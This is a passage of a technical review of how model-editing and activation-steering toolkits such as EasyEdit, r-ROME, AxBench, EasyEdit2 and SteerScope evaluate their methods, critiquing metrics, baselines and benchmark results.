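The averaged-key version prevents collapse, but its edits often fail on the facts that used to make GPT-2 XL collapse. Yang and colleagues found that it succeeded only 5% of the time on these facts, compared with over 90% for ordinary facts. The edit changes what the model returns for *k*, but a bare test prompt produces *b*, and for these facts the two are far apart. When they put one of ROME's random texts before the test prompt, success rose to 100%, though only 17% of rewordings worked. This remedy is awkward because users would have to add the text themselves. p-ROME might do better on these facts because it targets *b* directly, but neither paper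 reports its results on them separately.

### r-ROME reaches EasyEdit

EasyEdit reuses code from the ROME repository and inherited the error. On 18 April 2024, one of r-ROME's developers opened a request on EasyEdit's GitHub page, *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*. The maintainers agreed to add the corrected version, and the r-ROME team submitted the code, but the maintainers postponed the work until after 22 May because of a conference deadline. By mid-2024, EasyEdit's README listed r-ROME as a supported method.

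EasyEdit added r-ROME alongside the old method and still lists both. This keeps older results reproducible, but a user who selects "ROME" doesn't get r-ROME. In November 2024 the maintainers fixed "computational bugs" related to ROME and MEMIT and updated a table of published results. Two papers that report "ROME in EasyEdit" may therefore have used different code.

Some later studies have switched to r-ROME. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their experiments for *The Mirage of Model Editing* in EasyEdit and chose r-ROME because ROME's implementation uses keys inconsistently. Others still compare new methods with plain ROME.

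The 2025 results are much less favourable to r-ROME than those from GPT-J. After 1,000 sequential edits to Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3, it scored between 3% and 11% for reliability, even under the lenient scoring that was then standard. The 2024 experiment used different models, facts and measures of success. In the 2025 tests the model had to produce the new answer's tokens, whereas Gupta and colleagues required only that it give the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The correction removed the sudden collapses, but r-ROME is still a poor choice for long sequences of edits.

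### A stronger fine-tuning baseline

Fine-tuning is the obvious baseline for an editing method, because a specialised technique has little point if ordinary training works as well. Fine-tuning looked weak in EasyEdit's 2023 results. FT-L, a fine-tuning method from the ROME paper, scored 56.94% for reliability, compared with 92.45% for ROME, although both changed the same layer. Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes did not edit knowledge effectively.

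Much of the weakness came from the training objective. After an outside contributor suggested a different one in a GitHub issue, the maintainers added a new version, FT-M, on 1 March 2024. The paper's acknowledgements thank Damien de Mijolla for proposing alternative objectives. FT-M also trains a single MLP layer, but it minimises

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the new answer. The sum covers only the answer. The model still reads "The president of the US is", but training doesn't reward it for predicting those words, only for continuing with "Joe Biden".

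EasyEdit reports edit success, its equivalent of reliability, for both versions on Llama 2 7B. The six datasets belong to KnowEdit, a benchmark from the same group.

| Dataset | FT-L | FT-M | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent facts from Wikidata | 55.75 | 100.00 | 97.18 |
| ZsRE | 53.93 | 99.98 | 96.77 |
| False biographical details | 66.33 | 100.00 | 96.08 |
| Counterfactual statements | 45.15 | 100.00 | 98.57 |
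| Sentiment towards a topic | 49.50 | 46.10 | 45.79 |
| Erasing private information | 0.00 | 75.00 | 85.00 |

FT-M beat ROME on all four factual datasets and did less damage to other knowledge, with a locality score of 89.78% on ZsRE compared with 53.67% for ROME. A researcher who compared a new method only with FT-L could have reported a 40-point gain over fine-tuning that would have disappeared in a comparison with FT-M.

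ROME's locality score also deserves caution. The 2023 table lists it as 99.63%, also on Llama 2 and ZsRE. KnowEdit reorganised the ZsRE data, which may explain much of the gap between this score and KnowEdit's, but the project page lists both under the same dataset name.

Other researchers reached a similar conclusion about the objective in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024). They also trained only on the new answer, and added unedited facts to the training data so that the model would keep them. This made fine-tuning competitive with specialised editors.

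The fine-tuning baseline may still have been too weak after that. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) points out that editing code usually trains on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves to the next without returning, so later facts can overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times in small batches. With this schedule and a better choice of which weights to train, fine-tuning outperformed the leading editing methods by large margins. The paper also reports up to 100,000 edits, and models with up to 72 billion parameters, without loss of general abilities.

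### Feeding the model the correct answer

Many of the near-perfect scores in editing papers come from a test that uses teacher forcing, a technique that is normal in training but gives the model part of the answer. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have written.

Suppose an edit is meant to make the model answer "Joe Biden", but it fails and the model would still answer "Donald Trump". Treating each first and last name as one token, the test first checks the model's prediction after "The president of the US is". The model predicts "Donald", which is wrong. The test then supplies "Joe" and checks the next prediction, and the model correctly predicts "Biden". The edit scores 50%, although the model would never have named Biden by itself.

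Teacher forcing also ends the test at the last token of the correct answer, so anything the model might have generated after that token can't lower its score.

Yang and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used editing methods to correct each model's wrong answers. In the realistic version of the test, the prompt includes task instructions, the model writes its own answer until it stops naturally, and an LLM judges whether the answer is correct.

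On Llama 2 7B Chat, the six methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual evaluation. FT-M fell from 100% to 61%, r-ROME from 96% to 59%, and GRACE from 98% to 1%. The new questions can't explain most of the drop, because average reliability on ZsRE across three models fell from 96% to 44% when only the evaluation changed.

A controlled experiment with Llama 3 8B on 3,000 of the questions separates the causes. Each row below adds one change to the test and keeps the earlier changes. The figures are percentages.

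| Change to the test | FT-M | r-ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evaluation | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add task instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Stop supplying correct tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use an LLM judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

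Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct tokens, raised scores by 8 to 38 points in this sequence. It mattered less when the prompt was the bare question. There, removing it lowered scores by under 4 points for most methods and by 14 for WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory. For every method except GRACE, the largest drop came from letting the model end its own output, although the paper's abstract singles out teacher forcing.

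Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Some of these are arguably failures to stop rather than errors about the fact, so the strictest score may understate how well the edit worked. But a user would see the whole answer, and the old evaluation didn't show the problem at all.

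Sequential editing made the realistic scores far worse. After 1,000 edits, FT-M, which began as a weak baseline, averaged 40.5% across the three models, while the other methods averaged about 3%. The paper gives 9.3% for the others, but that figure matches the average with FT-M included.

In response, EasyEdit's maintainers added an optional script on 4 March 2025 that follows the paper's realistic test. The paper's lead author contributed the script. The maintainers also kept the teacher-forced evaluation, so a reliability score from EasyEdit is hard to interpret unless the study reporting it says which evaluation it used.

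## How toolkits score steered outputs

Steered text is harder to score than an edited fact. An edited fact has a correct answer, though even there the choice of test changed scores by tens of points. If the aim is to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge, thousands of different answers would succeed, and many of them would be useless for other reasons. The scoring code therefore has to measure both how much of the behaviour appears and how much of a normal answer remains.

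### AxBench step by step

EasyEdit2 and SteerScope both borrow their scoring from AxBench, so its choices matter beyond its own results. Wu and colleagues ran the following procedure for each method, at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B:

1. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features.
2. They generated 144 training examples for each concept. In half of them, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answers an ordinary instruction and works the concept into its answer. In the other half, the model they planned to steer answers other instructions normally.
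3. They computed or trained a steering vector from these examples. (SAE directions come ready-made.)
4. They drew 10 instructions for each concept from Alpaca-Eval, a set of typical requests to a chatbot. The steered model answered each one at 14 steering factors, in up to 128 tokens.
5. GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for the instruction and for fluency.
6. They picked the factor with the best overall score on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

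The split in the last step matters because each concept gets 14 attempts, and one could do well on five answers by luck that doesn't carry over to the other five. The split also means that most of the work goes into tuning. A method generates 140 answers per concept, or 70,000 in all, and the reported score is based on 2,500 of them.

In the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the mean difference between the two groups partly reflects the models' different writing styles. The topics also differ, because the positive examples use instructions that suit the concept, while the negative ones are a fixed mix of text, code and mathematics. Yang and colleagues avoided both problems in SteerScope by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both answers to the same instruction.

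### Why only five scores are possible

AxBench combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean. If *C*, *I* and *F* are the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, the overall score is

3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. Suppose one answer features the concept clearly but is only loosely on topic and a little awkward, for ratings of (2, 1, 1). Its score is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. Another answer features the concept and stays on topic but repeats one phrase until it becomes unreadable, for ratings of (2, 2, 0). Its score is 0. An ordinary average would give both answers 1.33, so a method could make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept more.

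With three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, the only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. An answer scores 0 if any of its ratings is 0, and at least 1 otherwise. The mean difference method averages 0.239, so at least three-quarters of its answers got a 0 on some rating. Low AxBench scores mostly reflect how often a method's answers score 0, and reveal little about the quality of the rest.

SteerScope computes a score for each answer before averaging, and reimplementations should do the same, because averaging the ratings first can give a different result. For example, half of a method's answers might feature the concept but ignore the instruction, (2, 0, 2), while the other half do the reverse, (0, 2, 2). Every answer scores 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first would give (1, 1, 2), which scores 1.2.

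### What the judge looks for

Yang and colleagues reprint the judge's three prompts, each of which requires a short explanation and then a rating. For the concept rating, the judge must disregard grammar and coherence. For the instruction rating, it must consider only whether the text is on the right topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". No rating covers whether the answer is true or helpful. If a user asked for the capital of Australia, a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge could wrongly reply "Sydney, which has a bridge as famous as the Golden Gate" and plausibly get full marks.

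The judge's ratings agree with people's ratings about as well as people's ratings agree with one another. Yang and colleagues cite a check from AxBench in which five participants each rated 30 steered answers. The correlation was 0.57 between participants and 0.58 between the judge and the participants. Both are moderate, so a single rating is unreliable. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most random error, but not a bias that affects every rating, such as a preference for one style of writing.

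Wu and colleagues ran the judge at a temperature of 1.0, which makes a language model pick its words partly at random. Rescoring saved answers therefore won't give exactly the same numbers, and an answer that first got a 1 can later get a 2. SteerScope sets the judge's temperature to 0, which removes most of this variation.

### Evaluators in EasyEdit2 and AI Steerability 360

EasyEdit2 offers several ways of scoring outputs, while AxBench offers one. EasyEdit2's evaluation module has rule-based evaluators (which apply fixed calculations to the text), classifiers trained to detect one property, and an LLM judge. To use the judge, the user names a concept, and the toolkit fills in a template and returns scores for concept, instruction and fluency, as in AxBench. Rules and classifiers take little compute and give repeatable results, but they work only for properties that already have a test.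 The judge can handle almost any concept but has the problems described above.

Xu and colleagues scored the main results in their EasyEdit2 paper with classifiers and a rule-based fluency metric instead of the judge. For safety, they had the steered models continue 1,200 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and counted a continuation as safe if the Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier, scored its toxicity below 0.5. For sentiment, they used another classifier to count positive answers.

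AI Steerability 360 leaves the choice of test to the user. Miehling and colleagues split the work between two classes of code:

- A use case defines the task. It holds the test data and the metrics, and it has one function that generates answers and another that scores them. Metrics can be general, such as perplexity, or specific to the task, such as whether an email really contains no commas.
- A benchmark runs a use case on several steering set-ups, including an unsteered one. It can repeat every generation, 10 times in the paper's example, so that users can see how much the scores vary by chance.

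The benchmark can also vary a method's settings. The user fixes some settings and, for the others, supplies a list of values or a grid or formula that generates them. The toolkit then tests every combination and can plot the results as a curve.

AI Steerability 360's benchmark class is more flexible than AxBench, but it standardises less. Two papers could use it with different data, metrics and ranges of steering strength, and their scores would not be comparable. The user also has to set aside separate data for choosing the strength. Someone who tries six strengths and reports the best score on the same prompts will slightly overstate the result.

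### How the metric changes the order

In EasyEdit2's published results, the best method changes with the metric. LM-Steer, one of the methods in the table, applies a learned transformation to the model's output embeddings, the vectors the model uses to pick the next token. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, safe answers (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, fluency | Gemma 2 9B, positive answers (%) | Gemma 2 9B, fluency |
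|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.38 | 4.708 | 59.38 | 4.901 |
| CAA | 66.88 | 4.371 | 72.76 | 4.949 |
| LM-Steer | 73.47 | 4.425 | 60.38 | 4.147 |
| Prompting | 60.13 | 4.676 | 66.96 | 4.021 |

Of the three methods tested on Qwen, LM-Steer produced the most safe answers and prompting the fewest, but prompting produced the most fluent text. A developer who cares only about toxicity would pick LM-Steer, and one who can't accept worse writing would probably pick prompting or leave the model unsteered.

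The fluency figures are based on n-grams, or runs of a few consecutive words. Such metrics usually reward variety, so they detect repetition but can miss a varied jumble of words. They can also rank methods differently than a judge model does. In the Gemma columns, prompting has the worst fluency and CAA the best. When GPT-4o mini judged fluency in SteerScope, prompting lowered Gemma 2 2B's score by only 0.01 points out of 2, while the mean difference, which is CAA's formula, lowered it by 0.26. The models and tasks differ between the two experiments, so the metric may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a claim that one method is "more fluent" means little without a description of how fluency was measured.

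Multiple-choice tests and free text can also rank methods differently, as they did for PCA and CAA in EasySteer's results for Llama. Even two ways of scoring the same multiple-choice answers can give different rankings. *FaithSteer-BENCH* reports both accuracy and the average probability of the target answer. On questions about coordinating with other AI systems, CAA gave Llama 2 7B Chat the higher accuracy (0.60 against 0.58 for ITI), while ITI gave it the higher probability (0.55 against 0.52). The accuracy gap is probably a single question, since most of the benchmark's accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions per test.

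A single score also doesn't show how a method would behave at other strengths. Wu and colleagues plotted the concept rating against the instruction rating and found that a larger factor always lowered the instruction rating. The concept rating rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later ones. Readers can use such a curve to compare two methods at the same instruction rating. The harmonic mean picks one point on the curve, but a developer with different priorities might have picked another.

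### One strength per concept or one for everything

AxBench uses a separate factor for each concept, so its scores show what a method can achieve with careful tuning. In an invented example, one concept scores 1.2 at a factor of 1 and 0 at a factor of 3, and another concept does the reverse. Tuning for each concept gives an average of 1.2, but using either factor for both concepts gives 0.6. The difference matters most for methods whose best factor varies a lot between concepts.

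*FaithSteer-BENCH* chooses one steering strength on held-out data and keeps it for every later evaluation, on the grounds that developers are unlikely to recalibrate a method for every new prompt format or shift in the data.

AxBench and *FaithSteer-BENCH* are similar in that neither retunes the steering strength for each prompt. AxBench tests the chosen strength on instructions that it didn't use for tuning. A developer who ships a single sycophancy vector could also reasonably spend time finding the best strength for sycophancy. The more important difference is that AxBench's test instructions resemble its tuning instructions, whereas *FaithSteer-BENCH* changes the prompts after fixing the strength.

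SteerScope's rule falls between the two. Yang and colleagues chose one factor per method and model for all the concepts together. They chose it on the same prompts they report results for, and acknowledge that this may inflate the methods' scores. The effect is probably small, because each choice is among at most 14 factors and uses scores averaged over thousands of answers. The held-out half matters much more for AxBench, which makes 500 such choices on five answers each.

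### FaithSteer-BENCH's three gates

The benchmark tests CAA, ITI and two kinds of PCA on eight behaviours, all with multiple-choice questions. A method has to pass three gates at its fixed strength:

- Gate 1 tests control on ordinary prompts. The average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the effect mustn't vary too much between questions.
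- Gate 2 tests general ability. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks may fall by at most 0.02.
- Gate 3 tests robustness. Under the worst of six stress conditions, the steered model must keep at least 80% of the probability it gave the target answer on ordinary prompts.

Four of the stress conditions change the wording or language of the prompt. They give the model a role, tell it to take a particular stance, relabel options A and B as 1 and 2, or translate the question into Chinese. The fifth encodes the question in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of characters. The sixth recomputes the vector from a tenth of the data.

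The main results cover CAA and ITI on four models. They are for refusal, the behaviour for which the benchmark reports all six conditions. All eight combinations of method and model failed Gate 1. CAA passed Gate 2 on every model, and ITI passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed Gate 3. The table gives the average probability of the target answer for CAA.

| Model | No steering | CAA | CAA, worst stress | Share kept |
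|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

*FaithSteer-BENCH* concludes that control on ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee control under stress, but its Gate 3 results are weak support for this. Gemma passed with a probability of 0.48 and Llama 2 7B failed with 0.51, because the gate measures the share of control kept under stress and Gemma started with less. Both probabilities are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options.

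Base64 accounts for nearly all the Gate 3 failures. Without it, seven of the eight combinations would pass, and only ITI on Llama 2 7B would fail. Under Base64, every model's accuracy was between 0.42 and 0.50, as expected if the models couldn't read the questions. The published Base64 results cover only steered models, so they can't show whether the steering failed or the models couldn't read the questions. The instruction to take a stance is a fairer test, and it weakened steering in several cases. For CAA on Llama 2 7B, it lowered the probability from 0.77 to 0.63, slightly below the unsteered model's score on ordinary prompts.

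The experiment also doesn't retune the steering strength for each condition, so it measures how methods perform at a fixed strength but not how much of the loss comes from keeping it fixed. If retuning wouldn't have helped, the problem lies in the vector or the model.

Two problems in the paper make the benchmark harder to reproduce. For each method, the paper reports the same figures for corrigibility as for hallucination on Llama 2 7B Chat, so one set is probably a copying error. It also defines the variance in Gate 1 in two ways, as the variance of the change in probability and as the variance of whether each answer is correct. Under the second definition, a method with 78% accuracy has a variance of 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 0.17, but the paper lists 0.05. Because the gate's limit is 0.02, code using the second definition would fail every method with an accuracy between about 2% and 98%.

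### SteerScope and the cost of steering

AxBench measures damage only through the instruction and fluency ratings. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues keep those two and add nine more measures of side effects:

- four scores for ability, covering general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy mathematics problems (MATH) and instructions that code can check (IFEval)
- two scores for safety, which are how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (JailbreakBench)
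- two scores for social bias, one on questions that lack the information needed to answer them and one on questions that include it (BBQ)
- one score for truthful answering (TruthfulQA).

For each measure, the code subtracts the steered model's score from the unsteered model's, reversing the sign where lower is better, and divides by the measure's range. The composite side effect is the average of the 11 results. A value of 0.10 means the measures got worse by an average of 10% of their range.

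The extra measures change the ranking at the top. A-PSR, a 2026 method that trains steering vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength for each token, beats prompting on AxBench's overall score. At its best factor, it raised Gemma 2 9B's concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. Prompting raised the concept rating less but caused fewer side effects. Every activation-steering method that achieved a higher concept rating than prompting also caused more side effects.

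Yang and colleagues conclude from this that activation steering doesn't yet surpass prompting. But A-PSR produces more of the concept than prompting does, so by the same test prompting doesn't surpass A-PSR either. The choice between them depends on how much damage a user will accept in exchange for more of the concept.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on how the 11 measures are weighted. The team drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat prompting on both the concept and the side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no method did so in over 99.8% of draws on either model. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 89% on Gemma 2 2B and 92% on the 9B model. So a user who cares about only one or two side effects might find a method that beats prompting on everything that matters to them.

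SteerScope also tests whether steering still works when the prompt is in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The table gives some of the results for Gemma 2 2B. The middle three columns show score changes for English prompts, on the judge's scale of 0 to 2, and the last column shows the share of the gain in overall score that remains in the other languages.

| Method | Concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss | Gain kept in other languages |
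|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The mean difference added almost as much of the concept in the other languages, but its overall score fell because the answers drifted off topic and became less fluent. A test that measured only the concept would not have detected these problems.

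SteerScope may slightly understate how well the mean difference works on Gemma 2 2B. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in both models because several newer methods were designed for that layer, but in AxBench the mean difference had done much better at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B.

The ranking of methods by damage also depends on which side effect is measured. On the 2B model, the 11 measures often ranked the methods differently. They agreed more on the 9B model, except for refusals of harmless requests, which correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other measures. One likely reason is that a method that makes the model refuse less often will do well on harmless requests and badly on harmful ones.

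## Which baselines the toolkits include

In AxBench the mean difference scores 0.239 out of 2, which looks poor beside prompting and quite good beside an SAE feature. The baselines in a comparison therefore largely decide how a method looks. Six of them are especially useful:

- No steering shows whether the method changed anything.
- A hand-written prompt shows what a user could achieve in a minute.
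- A generated prompt, which a language model writes, makes the result depend less on how hard the researchers tried to write a good one.
- Few-shot examples, which are worked examples in the prompt, give the model the kind of data that a steering method learns from.
- Fine-tuning shows what ordinary training achieves with that data.
- A random vector of the same length shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction at all.

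### What each project can run and what it ran

In the table, "ran" means the main published comparison includes the baseline. "Supported" means the package accommodates the baseline, but the published comparison leaves it out. A dash means the project's main description doesn't mention running or supporting it. The fine-tuning column covers only changes to the weights.

| Project | No steering | Hand-written prompt | Generated prompt | Few-shot examples | Fine-tuning | Random vector |
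|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | – | – | Ran | In some generated prompts | Ran | – |
| EasyEdit2 | Ran | Supported | Ran | – | – | – |
| EasySteer | Ran | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI Steerability 360 | Ran | Ran, as part of the task | Supported | Supported | Supported | – |
| Dialz | Ran | Ran | – | – | – | – |
| *SteeringSafety* | Ran | – | – | – | – | – |

Users of any of these packages can easily add a baseline marked with a dash by typing a prompt, setting the strength to zero or loading a vector of random numbers, but someone who only has the published results can't add it.

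AI Steerability 360 has the widest gap between the methods its code supports and the methods its experiments test. Miehling and colleagues built one interface for methods that change prompts, weights, activations or decoding, so a user could compare few-shot examples with CAA and fine-tuning in a single run. Their published benchmark compares just one method, PASTA, with the unsteered model. A further experiment combines PASTA with DeAL, which searches over possible continuations during generation.

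In the PASTA comparison, the test prompts already contain the instructions the model should follow, such as a ban on commas. The unsteered baseline is therefore a prompted model, so PASTA has to improve on prompting to show any gain.

EasySteer's tests on TruthfulQA don't include a prompting baseline. Xu and colleagues compared several steering methods only with an unsteered model, and PCA raised Llama's multiple-choice accuracy by 12 points. A prompt telling the model to beware of common misconceptions might have raised it as much. *SteeringSafety* also compares its five methods only with the unsteered model.

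None of the six projects reports results for a random vector. Bodin and colleagues used one, and it scored slightly higher than a CAA vector on Tülu. This control matters most when damaging the model can raise its score. For example, a toxicity classifier usually rates gibberish as safe, so a random vector strong enough to break the model could look like a safety improvement.

### Dialz's one-sentence prompt

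Dialz is the only one of the six toolkits whose paper includes a hand-written prompt as a baseline. Siddique and colleagues gave Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model, 150 requests designed to draw out stereotypes. For the prompting condition, they added a sentence asking for an answer that was "fair, unbiased and free from stereotypes", and for the steering condition, they used vectors from StereoSet, a dataset of sentence pairs about stereotypes. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10.

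| Condition | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.16 | 6.68 | 6.14 |
| Prompt | 4.86 | 4.48 | 4.94 |
| Steering vector | 2.04 | 4.26 | 2.78 |

The vector did better than the prompt on all three subjects, although only narrowly on gender. But the comparison favored the vector, because Siddique and colleagues matched its StereoSet data to each subject and used the same sentence for every prompt.

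A steered model can also improve its rating by refusing. In the paper's example, a user asks for a story about "a stereotypical black man", and the steered model declines to write one. That may well be the right response, but it would lower the rating for stereotypes whether or not the model had become less biased. The refusal might have scored lower on AxBench's instruction rating.

The paper's abstract calls steering vectors "a more powerful alternative to prompting or fine-tuning". The experiment supports the claim about prompting for one short prompt on one model, and it doesn't test fine-tuning.

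### AxBench's steering scores

AxBench has the strongest set of baselines. For its prompting baseline, a language model writes a system prompt for each concept, sometimes with worked examples. The table gives scores on a scale of 0 to 2, averaged over two layers in each of the two models.

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, in a few trained directions | 0.741 |
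| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | The weights, through small trained matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, with one trained vector | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | Activations, with one computed vector | 0.239 |
| SAE | Activations, with one SAE feature | 0.165 |

Prompting's lead is less uniform than the averages make it look. Wu and colleagues fully fine-tuned only the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, where full fine-tuning trailed prompting's average of about 0.71 by only about 0.04. The gap in the overall averages is 0.22 because prompting's average also includes other models.

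On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT, the best trained method in the original table, both score about 0.71. On the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting scores 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. Prompting's advantage therefore comes entirely from the larger model, which is presumably better at following instructions.

### Methods that AxBench has added

The AxBench repository has a public leaderboard for methods that steer with a single vector. It includes three later additions:

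- HyperSteer trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept. It averages 0.917.
- RePS trains a steering vector on pairs of responses and averages 0.720.
- A filtered version of SAE steering, which chooses its features more carefully, averages 0.508 on the 9B model.

HyperSteer ranks above prompting on the leaderboard, but its average covers only layer 20 of each of the two models. Prompting averages 0.903 in those two settings, 0.014 below HyperSteer.

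*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one featuring a concept and one ordinary. Training makes the response with the concept more likely relative to the ordinary one when the vector is added, and less likely when the vector is projected out. The same vector can therefore add a concept or suppress it.

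The RePS experiments also help explain AxBench's score of 0.026 for trained steering vectors. Wu and colleagues trained new vectors with the old objective, which simply makes the desired response more likely, but they searched for good training settings and varied the steering strength during training to match how the test uses the vectors. The average score rose to 0.650. The new RePS objective added another 0.07.

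Most of the improvement over 0.026 therefore came from better training of an existing method. The experiment changed the strength rule and the other settings together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. But the result supports the suspicion that a mismatch in strength severely lowered the original scores. Comparing a new method with the 0.026 version would have greatly exaggerated the new method's progress.

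### EasyEdit2's design

Xu and colleagues designed EasyEdit2 so that a prompt goes through the same pipeline as a steering vector. A user works through these steps:

1. The user writes a main settings file, which covers the whole run, and chooses a smaller file for each method.
2. The generator computes vectors from the training data, or the user loads ready-made ones from the toolkit's library. Prompting skips this step.
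3. The user can merge several vectors. The simplest option is a weighted sum, and others reduce conflicts between the vectors first.
4. The applier goes through the chosen methods and adds each to the same model, so a prompt and a vector can operate together.
5. The toolkit returns the steered model for immediate use, or writes its answers to a file for the evaluators.

EasyEdit2 includes hand-written and generated prompts, CAA, LM-Steer, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and Steering Target Atoms (STA), which uses an SAE to refine a CAA vector. At release, the toolkit had only a placeholder for methods that change decoding.

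The applier would make it easy to test whether a steering vector adds anything to a good prompt, which is often what users need to know, but the published experiments run each method separately.

### EasyEdit2's results in full

Xu and colleagues took training examples from 2,000 online comments in a toxicity dataset for safety, and from 2,000 sentences in film reviews for sentiment. They applied CAA and STA at layer 24 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B, a little over halfway through each model's layers.

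Each cell gives the percentage of safe or positive outputs, followed by the fluency score. STA has no Qwen results because Xu and colleagues list it as not applicable to that model.

| Test | No steering | CAA | STA | LM-Steer | Generated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, safety | 58.29 (4.619) | 64.72 (4.662) | 63.55 (4.672) | 63.80 (4.422) | 58.96 (4.481) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 59.38 (4.901) | 72.76 (4.949) | 72.78 (4.954) | 60.38 (4.147) | 66.96 (4.021) |
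| Qwen, safety | 58.38 (4.708) | 66.88 (4.371) | – | 73.47 (4.425) | 60.13 (4.676) |
| Qwen, sentiment | 55.54 (5.029) | 66.32 (5.050) | – | 59.38 (3.320) | 62.16 (4.140) |

Xu and colleagues point out that every method beats the unsteered model on its target. Some of the gains are tiny, though. The generated prompt raised Gemma's safety score by 0.67 points, or about 8 of the 1,200 test prompts. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, but is much less likely to produce CAA's gain of 6.43 points.

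Prompting did better on sentiment, raising the share of positive outputs by 7.6 points on Gemma and 6.6 on Qwen, a little over half of CAA's gain on each. But it lowered fluency by almost 0.9 on both models, while CAA left it about the same.

The fluency loss may be partly due to length. The usual n-gram measure is entropy, which is higher when a text contains many different word sequences. If no pair of words repeats, the entropy of the pairs is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so a 17-word answer would score 4 and a 33-word answer would score 5, even if both were perfectly written. If the prompt made the models more concise, their fluency scores would fall. The paper doesn't report answer lengths.

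On Qwen's sentiment test, LM-Steer raised positive outputs by less than 4 points and lowered fluency from 5.03 to 3.32, although it had the best score on Qwen's safety test.

### Why prompting wins in one test and barely helps in the other

At first sight, AxBench and EasyEdit2 contradict each other. Prompting scores almost four times as much as the mean difference in AxBench, but in EasyEdit2 CAA, which uses the same formula, beats prompting in all four tests. The two comparisons differ in several ways at once:

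| | AxBench | EasyEdit2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Chat models | Probably base models |
| Prompts | Generated for each concept | Generated, citing AxBench's approach |
| Task | Answer a request and mention a concept | Avoid toxic text, or write positive text |
| Score | One judge score for concept, instruction and fluency | A classifier for the target, with fluency separate |

The most obvious explanation is the difference between chat and base models. A chat model has been trained further to follow instructions, whereas a base model has only learned to continue text and may continue an instruction instead of following it.

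The EasyEdit2 paper doesn't make clear whether it tested base or chat models. It calls Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B "the base models", which can mean models without chat training or just the models under study. Its sample conversations use Gemma-2-9B-it, the chat version. But the results table leaves out the "it", and the safety test has models continue a text, so base models seem more likely.

Even if they were base models, this can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts worked fairly well for sentiment and hardly at all for safety with the same two models. The task, the particular prompt or the classifier must matter too.

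In the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues tried to make four Gemma chat models avoid a concept, and prompting beat steering vectors on all four. Prompting scored between 1.26 and 1.45 out of 2, while the best vectors scored between 1.03 and 1.21. These results count against one simple explanation, that prompts are good at adding things and bad at preventing them, at least for chat models.

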